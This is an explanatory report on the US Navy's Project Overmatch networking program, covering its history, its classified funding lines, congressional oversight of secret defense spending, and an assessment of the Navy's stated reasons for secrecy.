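# Secrecy, Classified Funding and Congressional Oversight of the US Navy's Project Overmatch

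## What is Project Overmatch, and how does Congress oversee secret defense spending?

Project Overmatch is the US Navy's program to build the networks, data systems and software that connect its ships, aircraft, uncrewed craft and weapons. Adm. Michael Gilday, then the Navy's top officer as chief of naval operations, started it on October 1, 2020. The Navy must ask Congress to fund Overmatch every year, as it does for any program, but it has withheld much of the program's budget from the public. The congressional committees that decide on the funding work under separate rules and can see far more.

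### Origin and purpose

Gilday set up the program in a memo to Rear Adm. Douglas Small, an engineering officer with a background in electronic warfare. In the memo, which the trade news site C4ISRNet quoted that month, Gilday wrote that the Navy's future ability to control the sea was at risk. He thought fixing this depended on crewed and uncrewed forces working together with the help of AI and machine learning, and he was "not confident" that the Navy was moving fast enough to build the network connecting them. He ranked the job second only to the Columbia-class ballistic missile submarine among the Navy's development priorities. Small was to report after 60 days and every 90 days after that. By mid-December he had presented the project at a classified event for more than 180 companies, according to the U.S. Navy.

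Small had to deliver the "naval operational architecture", Gilday's name for the networks, infrastructure, data and analytic tools that would link a scattered fleet. The Navy needs it because of how it expects to fight China. Under a concept called distributed maritime operations, ships spread out over a wide area instead of clustering around a carrier, which makes them harder to find and gives Chinese surveillance more to cover. But a ship on its own sees less and depends on what others see. If a drone or a radar plane detects a target, the track has to reach whichever ship or aircraft has a missile within range, even while the enemy is jamming communications.

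Small used the restaurant app Yelp to explain the technical idea, Breaking Defense reported in *Why are details of Navy's Project Overmatch so scarce* (2022). Yelp's makers do not have to check that the app works on each customer's Wi-Fi and cellular connections, because the phone's platform handles that. Overmatch is meant to give the Navy a similar platform, so that applications aboard ship keep working over whatever links are available. Gilday had described it in June 2021 as a software-defined system that could pass essentially any data over any network.

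The plan included uncrewed craft from the first day. In a second memo dated October 1, Gilday told Vice Adm. James Kilby, who was in charge of warfighting requirements, to work out how uncrewed ships and aircraft would fit into the architecture, according to *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (Hoehn, 2022), a report for the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the nonpartisan research staff of Congress. The early documents are vaguer about AI. The clearest public description of AI's intended role comes from the wider Pentagon concept, in which algorithms would sort data from many sensors, identify targets and recommend a weapon to the commander.

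That wider concept is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's plan for sharing battle data across all the services. Since 2023 the Pentagon has called it CJADC2, adding "combined" to include allies. Overmatch is the Navy's contribution. The Air Force has the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), and the Army has Project Convergence, a series of experiments and demonstrations. JADC2 itself is not a "program of record", a formal acquisition program with its own approved place in the budget, and the Joint Staff told Hoehn in 2021 that it did not intend to make it one. Congress therefore funds JADC2 through many separate budget lines belonging to the services and defense agencies, and there is no central account from which an outsider could work out the Navy's share.

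### Who runs it now, and how far it has spread

Small led Overmatch until he retired in August 2024. He also headed Naval Information Warfare Systems Command (NAVWAR), the San Diego organization that buys the Navy's communications and information systems. Seiko Okano succeeded him at NAVWAR, according to GovCIO Media's *Okano Takes Over NAVWAR After Small Retires*. She is now a vice admiral and the principal military deputy to the Navy's acquisition chief, and she remains Overmatch's "direct report program manager", the senior officer responsible for it. Under her, Marine Corps Col. Craig Clarkson replaced Navy Capt. Remil Capili as program manager on June 11, 2026, according to a Navy photo release by Go (2026), *New Program Manager takes over Project Overmatch*. Trade coverage has also called Rebecca Gassler, whom the Navy picked in December 2025 to run its drone purchases, Overmatch's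 director, but the June release names only Okano and Clarkson as being in charge.

The same release announced that Overmatch will move into a new organization for mission systems. The Navy launched that organization in May 2026 under an interim head, Jim Day, according to its launch announcement (PAE Mission Systems, 2026). Overmatch will serve as its "rapid capability cell", which looks for commercial technology to adopt, builds prototypes quickly and speeds equipment to the fleet to meet urgent needs. Neither announcement mentions what will happen to Overmatch's budget lines.

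The Navy has moved well beyond trials of Overmatch. It tested the system with the Carl Vinson carrier strike group in 2023 and had put updated versions on more ships by February 2024 (Demarest, 2024, *More Navy ships get Overmatch networking following Carl Vinson tests*). A month later, the commander of the Third Fleet said three carrier strike groups were equipped with it. *Anticipating the Future Fight* (Chen, 2026), a NAVWAR article of January 15, 2026, gives the latest Navy figure of more than 80 ships deploying with capabilities from Overmatch. Chen adds that the program's instructors had trained 590 sailors on five Overmatch systems. In 2025 they worked with 20 ships to install equipment and train crews, including on what the Navy calls "AI-supported warfighting".

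The count of 80 covers ships with at least one Overmatch product. Chen does not break it down by system, so it doesn't show how many ships have the full set or how well any of the products work. Cmdr. Rebecca Adams, who leads the fielding, acknowledged in the same article that sending products to ships ahead of the usual acquisition cycle brings risks, including limited training.

### How a secret program gets its money

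Overmatch is a small part of the Pentagon's secret spending. For fiscal 2025 it requested $89.9 billion in budget lines supporting "classified programs", or 10.6% of its $849.8 billion discretionary request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The true figure may be higher, because budget documents do not always identify classified programs as classified.

Most of that money sits in the budget of the Department of the Air Force, and an unspecified part of the Pentagon's classified total is "pass-through" funding, which the Pentagon requests and intelligence agencies spend. Some members of Congress object that pass-through funding makes the Air Force's budget look bigger than it is. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to move the money to other accounts in its fiscal 2019 defense bill, but the provision did not become law. That dispute is about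 whose budget the money appears in, so it has little bearing on a Navy program that withholds details of its own work.

A classified program goes through the same annual cycle as an open one, with a parallel set of papers for the secret parts.

The cycle begins with the president's budget request. The request divides research and development money, which matters most for a young program, into numbered lines called program elements. For an unclassified element, the service publishes a description of the work, a schedule and the costs. The Army told Hoehn, for example, that $43.7 million of its fiscal 2022 request for Project Convergence lay in two elements, 0602181A and 0603041A, both for research on "all domain convergence". For a classified element, the public may see a code name, a lump sum or nothing recognizable, while the service explains the purpose and cost to the congressional committees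 through secure channels. The Navy placed its fiscal 2022 request for Overmatch in three classified program elements.

The next step is authorization. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees review the request line by line and write the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy and authorizes an amount for each line but does not provide the money. Each committee also issues a report with the bill, often directing the Pentagon to brief the committee by a certain date or deliver a cost estimate, for example. These directives are not part of the statute, but the Pentagon has good reason to comply because the same committee will judge its next request.

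The money comes from appropriations acts, which the House and Senate Appropriations Committees draft through their defense subcommittees. Appropriators sometimes provide less than the Pentagon requests. In fiscal 2021, the request for ABMS, the Air Force's open counterpart to Overmatch, was $302.3 million. Congress provided $158.7 million, citing unjustified growth and "forward financing" (money requested before the program needs it), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2)* (2022).

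Readers can follow that cut because both the ABMS budget line and the explanation for the cut were public. When the committees cut, raise or put conditions on a classified line, they record the decision in a classified annex, a secret supplement to the report on the bill. Members, cleared staff and the Pentagon officials who have to carry out the decision can read the annex. Everyone else may see only a change in a total, or nothing at all. A committee's public silence about a secret program is therefore weak evidence that it made no comment in the annex.

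Oversight continues after the funding becomes law. The committees can call for briefings and written reports, or ask for an evaluation by the Pentagon's inspector general or an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress. Handling the secret material is awkward. A commission on reforming the Pentagon's budget process recommended "classified enclaves", secure systems through which the department could share budget papers, spending data and required reports with Congress at every level of classification.

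### What the labels mean and who may see behind them

Three kinds of restriction come up in discussions of Overmatch, and each has different consequences for Congress.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that is not legally secret but whose release the government restricts under a law, regulation or policy, such as technical data subject to export controls or a contractor's proprietary material. Recipients need a lawful government purpose but not a security clearance, so members of Congress and their staff can receive it in the course of their work, whether or not they sit on a defense committee. The public often cannot get access to it, so a report marked CUI may reach Congress in full and never appear on a public website.

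Information is classified when an official judges that disclosing it would damage national security. It is labeled confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how grave the damage would be. Members of Congress do not go through the clearance investigations that officials and contractors face. An Air Force instruction quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks government secrecy, treats members' clearances as automatic when they take office. Their staff do need clearances. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress*, in the House, members and employees also swear a secrecy oath, and committee rules decide who may read a committee's classified papers and where. A member who does not sit on a relevant committee may have to ask it for access. The armed services, appropriations and intelligence committees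 in each chamber have jurisdiction over classified lines in the defense budget.

Special access programs are classified programs with tighter limits on who may know about them than their classification level would require. The Pentagon admits that "acknowledged" programs exist, while the existence of an "unacknowledged" program is itself classified. Both kinds must be reported to Congress. Under the Air Force instruction, members of the defense committees have access to all of them except a small number of "waived" programs, which the Pentagon considers extremely sensitive.

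The rules for reporting special access programs to Congress date from December 1987 and are in section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. The Pentagon must notify the defense committees and then wait 30 days before starting a program. It must normally give them 14 days' notice before changing a program's classification or making classified information about it public. For a waived program, the secretary of defense can decide case by case to leave information out of reports to the full committees, but must give it to the chair and senior minority member of each. The Federation of American Scientists says eight people are informed. Under the statute's wording, the number could be twelve, because it lists the two defense appropriations subcommittees separately from their parent committees.

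Section 119 also required an annual report describing every special access program, its milestones, its past costs and its expected costs over several years. An editorial note in the Code gives December 31, 2021, as the end date for that requirement and for the annual report on new programs. Four days before that date, Congress strengthened the defense committees' right to information about classified programs. It added a provision to the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, the section on a lighter form of access control, that forbids the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence from taking any action that would limit the committees' access to classified programs within their jurisdiction.

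Which of these rules govern Overmatch depends on whether the Navy runs any part of it as a special access program. Hoehn calls its program elements classified but does not address this. The 2021 provision is worded broadly enough to apply either way, so under the law as written, the committees that authorize and fund Overmatch can still see budget lines that the Navy hides from the public.

Congress's access to classified programs does not ensure that it reviews them. The Federation of American Scientists reported that a 2010 Air Force directive barred anyone in that service from briefing Congress on a special access program without approval from the Pentagon's central office for such programs. Even committees entitled to the information therefore needed that office's approval for an Air Force briefing. The Congressional Research Service notes that members and their staff also need time to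 review classified budget lines and judge whether the money is well spent.

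## What has the Navy disclosed about Overmatch, and what has it withheld?

People outside Congress have learned what Overmatch costs from summary tables, press briefings and answers to reporters' questions. The Navy gave no total in 2021 but published totals in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 it gave a figure to one news outlet, while the command that runs the program refused to give any figure to another. The table below separates what the Navy requested from what it received.

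| Fiscal year | Requested | Enacted or received | What the public could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Not published | $73 million, or $79 million in a later Navy table | At the time, only that three classified research lines had grown |
| 2023 | $195 million | $226 million | A total without a breakdown |
| 2024 | $192 million | No figure found | A total without a breakdown |
| 2025 | $139.8 million in "core funding" | No figure found | A one-year and a five-year total, alongside a refusal to give figures |
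| 2026 | No figure found | No figure found | Only much larger Navy and Pentagon totals |
| 2027 | No figure found | No figure found | Only much larger Navy and Pentagon totals |

### From classified lines to published totals

Rear Adm. John Gumbleton, then the Navy's budget chief, briefed reporters on the fiscal 2022 request in late May 2021. He said Overmatch had three research and development lines that "also happen to be classified" and that their values had gone up, but he gave no amounts, according to C4ISRNET's *Classified Navy JADC2 budget plan has a few spending hints*. Tadjdeh's *Navy Dedicates More Resources To Secretive Project Overmatch* reports that he also said the program "competes quite well for funds" and that he wouldn't call it "resource-limited at all". The Biden administration did not publish five-year projections with that budget, so outsiders could not use them to identify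 a trend.

A year later the Navy published a total request of $195 million for fiscal 2023, up 167% from the $73 million it had received for 2022, Navy Times reported. The Navy did not explain the increase. Navy Times suggested that part of it might come from a 2021 decision to move authority over networks and information technology to the Overmatch office. If so, some of the increase would fund work the Navy was already doing.

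Congress provided $226 million for Overmatch in fiscal 2023, more than the Navy had requested. The Navy then requested $192 million for fiscal 2024 and did not respond when Demarest asked about the decrease (*US Navy wants 192 million for secretive Overmatch networking effort*, 2023). A spokeswoman later told Inside Defense that the 2023 figure had reached that level after Congress added funds and refined the project's "core activities".

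Inside Defense also reported that $192 million was $16 million more than the Navy's fiscal 2023 request, which would make that request $176 million, not $195 million. The Navy may have recalculated the earlier figure after redefining the core activities, but it has not publicly explained the difference. Congress added either $31 million or $50 million to the request, depending on which figure is right.

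### The 2024 refusal

In March 2024 the Navy disclosed more than it ever had about Overmatch's future cost. Its "core funding" request was $139.8 million for fiscal 2025 and $716.7 million over five years, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy plans to spend more than $700M on secretive Project Overmatch*. Rear Adm. Ben Reynolds, who by then held Gumbleton's job, told reporters at a budget preview that the money would pay for software development and some hardware aboard ships.

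That same month, NAVWAR, the Navy's information systems command, refused to discuss the fiscal 2025 budget. A spokesperson told Demarest that the budget information was controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is restricted but not classified, so the command was "unable to provide the requested information at this time". Demarest wrote that it was unclear why the Navy could release such information for earlier years but not for fiscal 2025.

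Demarest's article quotes Reynolds's remarks from the Pentagon briefing, so the Navy's budget office had already discussed the program's funding with reporters when NAVWAR's refusal appeared. The two offices may have applied different rules, or NAVWAR may have taken Demarest's question about "potential spending details" as a request for a breakdown. Either way, the Navy was now restricting budget information under a lesser label than the one it had used for the research lines in 2021.

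The $139.8 million is 27% below the previous year's request, but that doesn't show that the program was shrinking. The Navy had not described the earlier totals as "core funding", and it did not say what the term excluded. The five-year plan averages about $143 million a year, so the Navy was planning fairly level spending on whatever it counts as core.

Overmatch also disappeared from a Navy budget table that spring. The Department of the Navy's slides for its fiscal 2024 request had listed it among major systems in the research and development budget. *Department of the Navy PB FY 2025* (Reynolds, 2024), presented to an industry association on March 21, included an updated version of the table without Overmatch. The updated table also dropped the rows for satellite communications and for command and control systems, so the Navy may only have been shortening it.

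### Do the totals include the classified lines?

The published totals probably include at least some of the classified money. Gumbleton described Overmatch's fiscal 2022 funding as three classified research lines, and the Navy later published totals of $73 million and $79 million for that year. It is hard to see what those totals could cover if the Navy had left out all three lines.

It is unclear whether the totals include all of the classified money. The 2023 table places Overmatch under an "Information Warfare" heading, with a note that the category "spans multiple appropriations". The Navy did not specify which appropriations fed the Overmatch row, or whether it had counted every classified line. The later term "core funding" also implies other funding, and Demarest wrote in 2024 that the Navy had sought "at least" $192 million for the previous year. It is safest to treat all the published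 totals as minimums.

In the same table, the Navy printed "$XX" in place of the fiscal 2022 and 2023 amounts for its next-generation fighter, the F/A-XX, but printed all three years of Overmatch figures in full. Navy budget officials evidently did not think in March 2023 that Overmatch's total needed protection, which makes NAVWAR's refusal a year later harder to explain.

### Fiscal 2026 and 2027

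For the two most recent budgets, we found no public figure for Overmatch's funding. Janes reported that the Navy requested about $29.2 billion for all research and development in fiscal 2026. About $3.5 billion of that depended on a reconciliation bill, which Congress passes separately from the annual appropriations.

The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, has published a line-by-line plan for its reconciliation money, the *FY 2026 Mandatory Funding Allocation Plan*, which totals $153.3 billion. Appropriators added a column for this money to their fiscal 2026 tables. Neither helps much in tracing Overmatch, because the program's funding is in lines that do not carry its name. For the regular appropriation, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* leaves changes to classified programs to its classified annex.

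Navy officials Potter, Austin and Behning presented the next request to a House Armed Services subcommittee in May 2026 (*Department of the Navy Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, 2026). The lack of a public Overmatch figure for these years does not prove that the Navy refused to give one. It had released the fiscal 2025 figure to the press and could have released later ones in a briefing that drew little coverage.

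### Overmatch's share of the Pentagon effort

The Pentagon has publicly listed Overmatch alongside the other parts of JADC2 for only one budget request, that of fiscal 2024. The department announced a $1.4 billion request for JADC2 in March 2023 without a breakdown. Kathleen Miller, a senior official in the Pentagon comptroller's office, provided one at an industry conference that July, according to Carberry's article on senators' trouble tracking the money, *Congress Seeks Clarity on JADC2 Spending*.

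| Part of the request | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Digital and AI Office | $615 million | 43.9% |
| Air Force's ABMS | $500 million | 35.7% |
| Navy's Overmatch | $192 million | 13.7% |
| Army's Project Convergence | $66 million | 4.7% |
| Joint Staff work | $28 million | 2.0% |
| Total | $1,401 million | 100% |

Overmatch was about a seventh of the request and a quarter of the $758 million for the three services' own programs. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which received the largest share, handles JADC2's common data layer, software for commanders and a series of experiments.

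These are shares of the spending on a list that Pentagon officials drew up. Miller said the list left out much of the hardware that would connect through JADC2, such as sensors, radars and communications systems. It also left out about $385 million for AI and machine learning that would benefit JADC2 but had broader uses. Counting that money would lower Overmatch's share to 10.8%. The share could rise again if the radios and radars on Navy ships were included, but nobody has published the figures needed to calculate this.

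The Navy's wish list for fiscal 2024 gives an idea of how large the omitted costs can be. Each year the services send Congress a list of "unfunded priorities", items left out of the president's budget. The Navy asked for $186 million to help bring its Zumwalt-class destroyers into the Overmatch network, according to Defense News' *US Navy pitches short readiness focused budget wish list to Congress* (2023). It also asked for $45 million for the Maritime Targeting Cell-Afloat, a system for combining data from many sensors, which it said "directly supports" Overmatch. The two items totaled $231 million, more than the entire Overmatch request, and the Navy described both openly. Another item on the list, VIOLET, was classified, and no public information connects it to Overmatch.

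### How open are the Army and the Air Force?

Navy Times reported that by 2022 the Army and Air Force had invited reporters to demonstrations of their JADC2 work and documented the spending in their budget requests. The Navy had done less of both. Small, then head of the program, said the Navy had been "very deliberate about keeping a low profile".

The Air Force is the most open about money. Its ABMS program has its own budget line, while neither the Navy's Overmatch nor the Army's Project Convergence had one as of 2023, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget research service. The Army's openness therefore comes more from its demonstrations and the unclassified research lines it has identified.

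JADC2 also has no central account, so its spending would be hard to add up even if the Navy had declassified everything. Federal Budget IQ found JADC2 money in at least six research program elements, one procurement line and several operations accounts. Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said in April 2022 that adding up all the pieces was "a real task in and of itself", according to C4ISRNET's *Navy working with services on data, but Project Overmatch details remain scarce*.

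### Guessing from the open budget

Before the Navy published any totals, analysts tried to infer its plans from visible budget lines. For fiscal 2022, the Navy requested $5.8 billion for information warfare systems, including $1.19 billion for enterprise networks. Its unfunded priorities list that year included $53.9 million to speed up work on the naval tactical grid and $87 million for more resilient communications and navigation on supply ships, both listed right after a destroyer.

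Rob Carey, a former Navy chief information officer, told C4ISRNET that the grid's high place on the list "does say a lot". Juliana Vida, a former deputy in the same office, was encouraged that budgets mentioned Overmatch and attached large sums to it. Both worked for companies that sell data software, Carey for Cloudera and Vida for Splunk, so neither was a neutral observer. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, thought the Navy was spending on communications with enough bandwidth and a short enough delay for real-time decisions, on making systems work together across three existing networks, and on making its transmissions harder to detect. He said further details were classified.

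The open budget lines can give a rough idea of the Navy's priorities, but they are a poor guide to what Overmatch costs or does because they pay for so much else. The enterprise networks request was about 16 times the $73 million that the Navy later reported for Overmatch for fiscal 2022. Using the request to estimate the program's cost would therefore have greatly overstated it, unless the reported figure left out a great deal of classified money.

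The Navy also changes what it counts in these categories. In 2023 it put its fiscal 2024 request for electronic warfare systems at $770 million. A year later, Reynolds's slides listed the same request at $947 million. The $177 million difference is nearly as large as the Overmatch request for that year, so an outsider could easily mistake a change in bookkeeping for a new secret project.

Unfunded lists show what a service would buy if Congress gave it more than it requested, which Congress may not do. The $53.9 million for the tactical grid was on such a list, so it wasn't part of the fiscal 2022 request. It can't be counted in Overmatch's budget without evidence that Congress funded it and that the program's office spent it.

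Matching a classified line to a known program is harder still. A Navy line code-named Link Plumeria had a larger planned research budget than the B-21 bomber over the same period. So large a budget made the F/A-XX fighter the obvious candidate, but the Navy still refused to confirm the connection in May 2023. The White House budget office confirmed it that July, according to Aviation Week's *White House Connects Secret Code Name Next Navy Fighter*. Overmatch's three lines are far smaller and would be much easier to miss.

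### Design, ships, AI and test results

Besides withholding funding information, the Navy has described Overmatch's design only in general terms. At a conference in February 2024, Small said that delivering software updates to ships over the air had become routine in the previous year and a half, DefenseScoop reported. These descriptions leave out how the software chooses between links and how much data still gets through when an enemy jams them. In April 2022, Rear Adm. Susan BryerJoyner, a Navy cybersecurity leader, declined to share "any insights as to our progress" or to discuss shortfalls.

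The Navy has become more open about how many ships have the system, though not consistently. In early 2024 a spokesperson confirmed that at least three carrier strike groups had it but would not name them. At about the same time, DefenseScoop reported that Carrier Strike Group 1 had tested the system and that Groups 4 and 15 were receiving it. When Small discussed exact numbers, he would say only that "it's more than strike groups", according to Federal News Network's *Project Overmatch*. In its summary of 2024, the Navy then published a count of five carrier strike groups and two maritime operations centers, the headquarters from which commanders direct a fleet. By January 2026 it was counting ships instead and reported more than 80.

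The Navy has disclosed much less about AI. *5 Key Navy Project Overmatch Updates* (Host, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Navy credited Capili, the outgoing program manager, with helping to put AI to use throughout the fleet. That could mean software that identifies targets or recommends weapons, or software that manages network traffic, and these carry very different risks. The budget figures don't clarify which, because the Navy has never said how much of Overmatch's total goes to AI.

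The Navy has not published test results from the Carl Vinson trials or later deployments. Small called the program "absolutely on track" before the first deployment, and in 2024 a spokesperson said the rollout was "way ahead" of a fiscal 2025 deadline set by the chief of naval operations. Both statements are about the schedule, and outsiders cannot check them because the Navy has not released detailed milestones. Receiving the equipment early also does not show that a ship can reliably pass a target track under jamming.

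## Why does the Navy keep Overmatch secret, and do its reasons hold?

Navy officers and the analysts who support them say openness about Overmatch would help China and Russia copy the system, attack it or predict which ships will get it next. Those are good reasons to hide how the network works and where it is weak, but poor reasons to hide the program's annual cost, which the Navy has published more than once.

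### What Navy officers have said

Small told Breaking Defense at a naval conference in February 2022 that the Navy was keeping a low profile "for good reason". "Our competitors steal everything," he said. "And frankly, they're not ashamed of it."

BryerJoyner gave a different reason on April 5 of that year, when she declined to discuss the program's progress. "Our goal is to not make the adversaries' job easier," she said, according to C4ISRNET. She said the Navy did not want to draw attention to "any specific capabilities or shortfalls that we have" and that people "will not hear a lot about Project Overmatch".

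Gilday was asked about the next steps on April 3, 2023, while the Carl Vinson strike group was testing the system off California. "I won't talk about publicly where we're going next," he said, according to Defense Daily. *Navy tests secret Project Overmatch tech with Carl Vinson strike group* (Demarest, 2023) reports that he said the tests were on track but gave no details.

Officers who spoke about Overmatch in 2025 and 2026 mostly described what it does and said little about why so much of it is secret. Kilby, by then the acting chief of naval operations, said in April 2025 that he wanted to communicate "across every single modality I have at sea", with the system choosing the quickest route for each message. DefenseScoop's *How the Navy's vision to enhance readiness and lethality by 2027* (2025) reports that he also credited Okano with using AI for "automatic target recognition". That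 is a more specific use of AI than the Navy usually mentions, though Kilby did not say whether Overmatch supplies the software.

### Theft of designs

A rival that obtained Overmatch's code or design documents could copy them and skip years of trial and error. China could use them to build its own counterpart to Overmatch. It is working on Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, which would link its commanders and sensors so that it can quickly direct fire at an opponent's weak points, according to Defense News' *Overmatch secrecy needed as China, Russia surveil US Navy, experts say* (2023).

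But Small has also said that Overmatch's approach is to bring the best commercial technology into the Navy. He told Defense News in November 2022 that he wanted to update ships the way Tesla updates cars and Amazon updates its website. Chinese engineers can study those methods without stealing anything from the Navy. Clarkson, who now manages the program, may rely on existing products even more. *Project Overmatch's New Boss Brings a Fast-Follower Philosophy to Capability Delivery* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) reports that in his previous job, on the Marine Corps' counterpart to Overmatch, he preferred adapting software the Marines already had to building new systems.

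Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has the best answer to this objection. He said in January 2023 that China and Russia would most love to know how the Navy is "stitching everything together". Even if anyone can buy the parts, buying them would not reveal how the Navy combines them. This justifies protecting the code, the interfaces between systems and the way the Navy configures them, but not hiding a general description of Overmatch, which the Navy's supporters have freely provided. Clark, for example, told *National Defense* magazine in 2023 that Overmatch uses software to translate automatically between communication systems that otherwise could not connect.

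Small's remark about theft is also a better argument for secure computers than for public silence. Hackers steal files by breaking into networks, which they can do however little the Navy tells reporters. Classifying a design helps because everyone who handles it must keep it on secured systems. Silence helps mainly by making it harder for hackers to learn whom to target, and the Navy has released some of those names. In 2025 it said that Palantir and Anduril, two defense technology companies, had worked with Overmatch on a system to collect, move and store Navy data, according to a release on DVIDS, the military's media service.

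### What the Navy shares with companies, allies and outside experts

The Navy has shared parts of Overmatch with companies since the classified briefing it held for them in 2020. GovCIO Media's *Navy Leaders Say Project Overmatch Ahead of Delivery Timelines* reports that in April 2024 Vice Adm. Karl Thomas, the director of naval intelligence, called Overmatch a "Manhattan Project-like thing" and in the same discussion asked companies to supply applications for it. Dennis Crall, a retired Marine lieutenant general, said he thought the Manhattan Project was easier, because this effort needs a partnership with industry that the military has never had.

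Allies are even closer to the program. Gilday said in October 2022 that the Navy was "not holding back" with them. The following February, Small said the program already had an agreement with the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to C4ISRNET's *Navy's Project Overmatch boss pushing hard for international synergy* (2023). In October 2024 the five countries signed a formal project arrangement that lets each of the four allies place up to two people in the Overmatch office in San Diego. Canada had one working there full time by September 2025, according to NAVWAR's *Project Overmatch and Five Eyes Coalition Partners Strengthen Ties* (2025). The partners were also building a shared laboratory and planned to demonstrate their joint network at RIMPAC 2026, a large naval exercise in the Pacific.

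Overmatch can still be secret even though many people know about it, because sharing information with cleared partners is very different from publishing it. The partners accept legal limits on what they can do with the information, and China learns nothing unless one of them leaks it or gets hacked. Sharing also benefits the Navy, which needs the companies' software and expects to fight alongside the allies' ships.

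However, each new partner gives hackers another network to attack. If "competitors steal everything", the Navy is accepting a real risk by sharing technical details this widely. Publishing an annual budget total would add very little to that risk.

New Zealand takes part in Overmatch. In 2025 its public broadcaster, RNZ, asked for details of Overmatch and any similar arrangements. The New Zealand Defence Force (2025) declined, partly because the request was so broad. It added that much of the information about Overmatch and two related US projects was classified and concerned combat capabilities and the ability to work with partners.

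RNZ asked narrower questions in April 2026 and got answers. The New Zealand Defence Force (2026) confirmed that its personnel were helping to develop a network for command and control, "including long-range fires", and would run experiments at RIMPAC in support of Overmatch. It had spent about NZ$154,000 that financial year on travel to development events. A travel bill reveals much less than a program budget would, so the comparison with the US Navy is limited. Still, New Zealand explained the purpose of the work and disclosed its travel spending while keeping the capabilities secret.

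At the request of NAVWAR's commander, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, organized a one-time classified meeting between outside experts and leaders of Overmatch and the Air Force's ABMS. The experts were to comment on new technologies and on how the two programs could work together, according to the Academies' *Inter-Service Discussions about Advanced Battle Management System and Project Overmatch*. The plan was to give the Navy a transcript but not to write a report.

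That meeting shows that the Navy can get outside advice without giving up secrecy, but it was not an independent evaluation. The experts spoke as individuals on topics set in advance, and the public cannot learn whether they found any problems.

### Attack on the network

Clark has made the most detailed case that secrecy protects the fleet from attack. In 2021 he told C4ISRNET that an adversary could cripple an entire fleet with a single attack on its communications, which would be much harder to do to an Army unit or a group of aircraft. Ships move too slowly to re-form quickly, and the open sea has no terrain where they can hide and regroup. In January 2023 he added that China sees the US command and communications network as "our linchpin and our greatest vulnerability", and that details of how the Navy manages it could help China dismantle it.

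Carey, the former Navy chief information officer, agreed. He expected the next war to begin with attacks on networks before anyone fired a missile, and said, "I think the Navy smartly has classified this." His job at Cloudera gave him a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the Navy, but his argument doesn't depend on that. Drexel, who was at a think tank, made much the same point, calling the network a "stated high-priority target" in Chinese and Russian military doctrine.

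The argument is convincing for technical details. Jamming works better when the attacker knows which frequencies and signals to expect. An attacker who knows how the software picks a backup link could try to push traffic onto one that is easier to intercept. The argument is most convincing for the "shortfalls" that BryerJoyner mentioned. If the Navy published a test report saying that target tracks arrive late under one kind of jamming, China would know which kind to use. The Navy therefore has good reason not to publish full test results, even though withholding them leaves outsiders unable to judge how well Overmatch works.

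Clark's argument is in some tension with Overmatch's purpose, which is to make the loss of any one link matter less. If Overmatch works, a single attack should do less damage than Clark fears, and the Navy should have less to lose by describing the program. But putting the same software on many ships could let an attacker use a single flaw against many of them at once.

The Army and Air Force also expect enemies to attack their networks, yet they have let reporters watch demonstrations. The Navy even brought Overmatch technology to the Army's Project Convergence exercise in the fall of 2022. Clark's point about ships having nowhere to hide is a fair reason for the Navy to be more careful than the Army, but it doesn't explain why the Navy could not hold a limited demonstration of its own, showing that a message gets through without revealing how to block it. No public evidence shows that openness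 has harmed the other services, but they would probably classify any such evidence.

Clark also argues that secrecy helps deter China. He said in 2022 that if Chinese leaders don't know what the Navy is putting together, they will be less certain of winning on terms they could accept. The Senate Armed Services Committee took nearly the opposite view of an earlier program, a national cybersecurity initiative. It thought excessive classification undermined deterrence, because adversaries need to know something about a capability to fear it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cyber Security Initiative is Too Secret, SASC Says*.

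These views are compatible if the Navy reveals that Overmatch exists and is widely used but hides how it works. That is roughly what the Navy does now. Deterrence is not a reason to hide the budget, since a large published total would be another sign that the program is serious.

### Disclosure of fleet plans

Gilday did not explain why he wouldn't say which strike group would get Overmatch next, but the military reason is fairly clear. If China knew, it would also know which groups would sail without the system, and it could plan to watch the newly equipped ships and record their transmissions.

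But the Navy had already revealed the outline of the plan. In January 2022 an admiral confirmed that it was working to put Overmatch on four aircraft carriers. That November, Small said the Navy would equip one carrier strike group in 2023 and continue until all 11 had the hardware and software. When reporters pressed him, Gilday himself confirmed that the expansion in the Pacific would include the 7th Fleet, according to Defense Daily. NAVWAR's *From the Flightline to the Deckplates and the Digital Edge* (2026) disclosed that the program had delivered AI and command-and-control tools to units in the US Central Command area, which covers the Middle East.

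Gilday's refusal still makes some sense despite these disclosures. The 7th Fleet operates in the western Pacific, so it was an obvious place to send a network designed for a war with China, and Beijing learned little from the confirmation. It would be more useful to an enemy to know when and in what order ships will get the system, but that information loses much of its value once the ships are equipped and at sea. This argument therefore gives the Navy a reason to withhold a schedule for a year or two, but little reason to keep old schedules secret.

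### Would these reasons justify hiding the yearly total?

A figure such as $192 million covers many kinds of work, so nobody could use it to copy Overmatch or find a weakness in it. The best argument for hiding the totals is that several years of them would reveal a trend. A rising budget might show that the Navy had moved from writing software to installing equipment, and a falling one might suggest trouble. The large increase requested for fiscal 2023, for example, coincided with preparations for the first strike group deployment.

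In that case, though, the Navy had announced the deployment itself. China could also learn more about the program's importance from Gilday's public ranking of the Navy's priorities than from the budget. Changes in what the Navy counts also make the budget totals less clear.

The argument about trends is much stronger for a detailed breakdown than for the total. A sudden increase in spending on one type of jam-resistant radio could reveal a shortfall to an enemy. The Navy therefore has a reasonable case for classifying the contents of its research lines, but a weak one for withholding their total.

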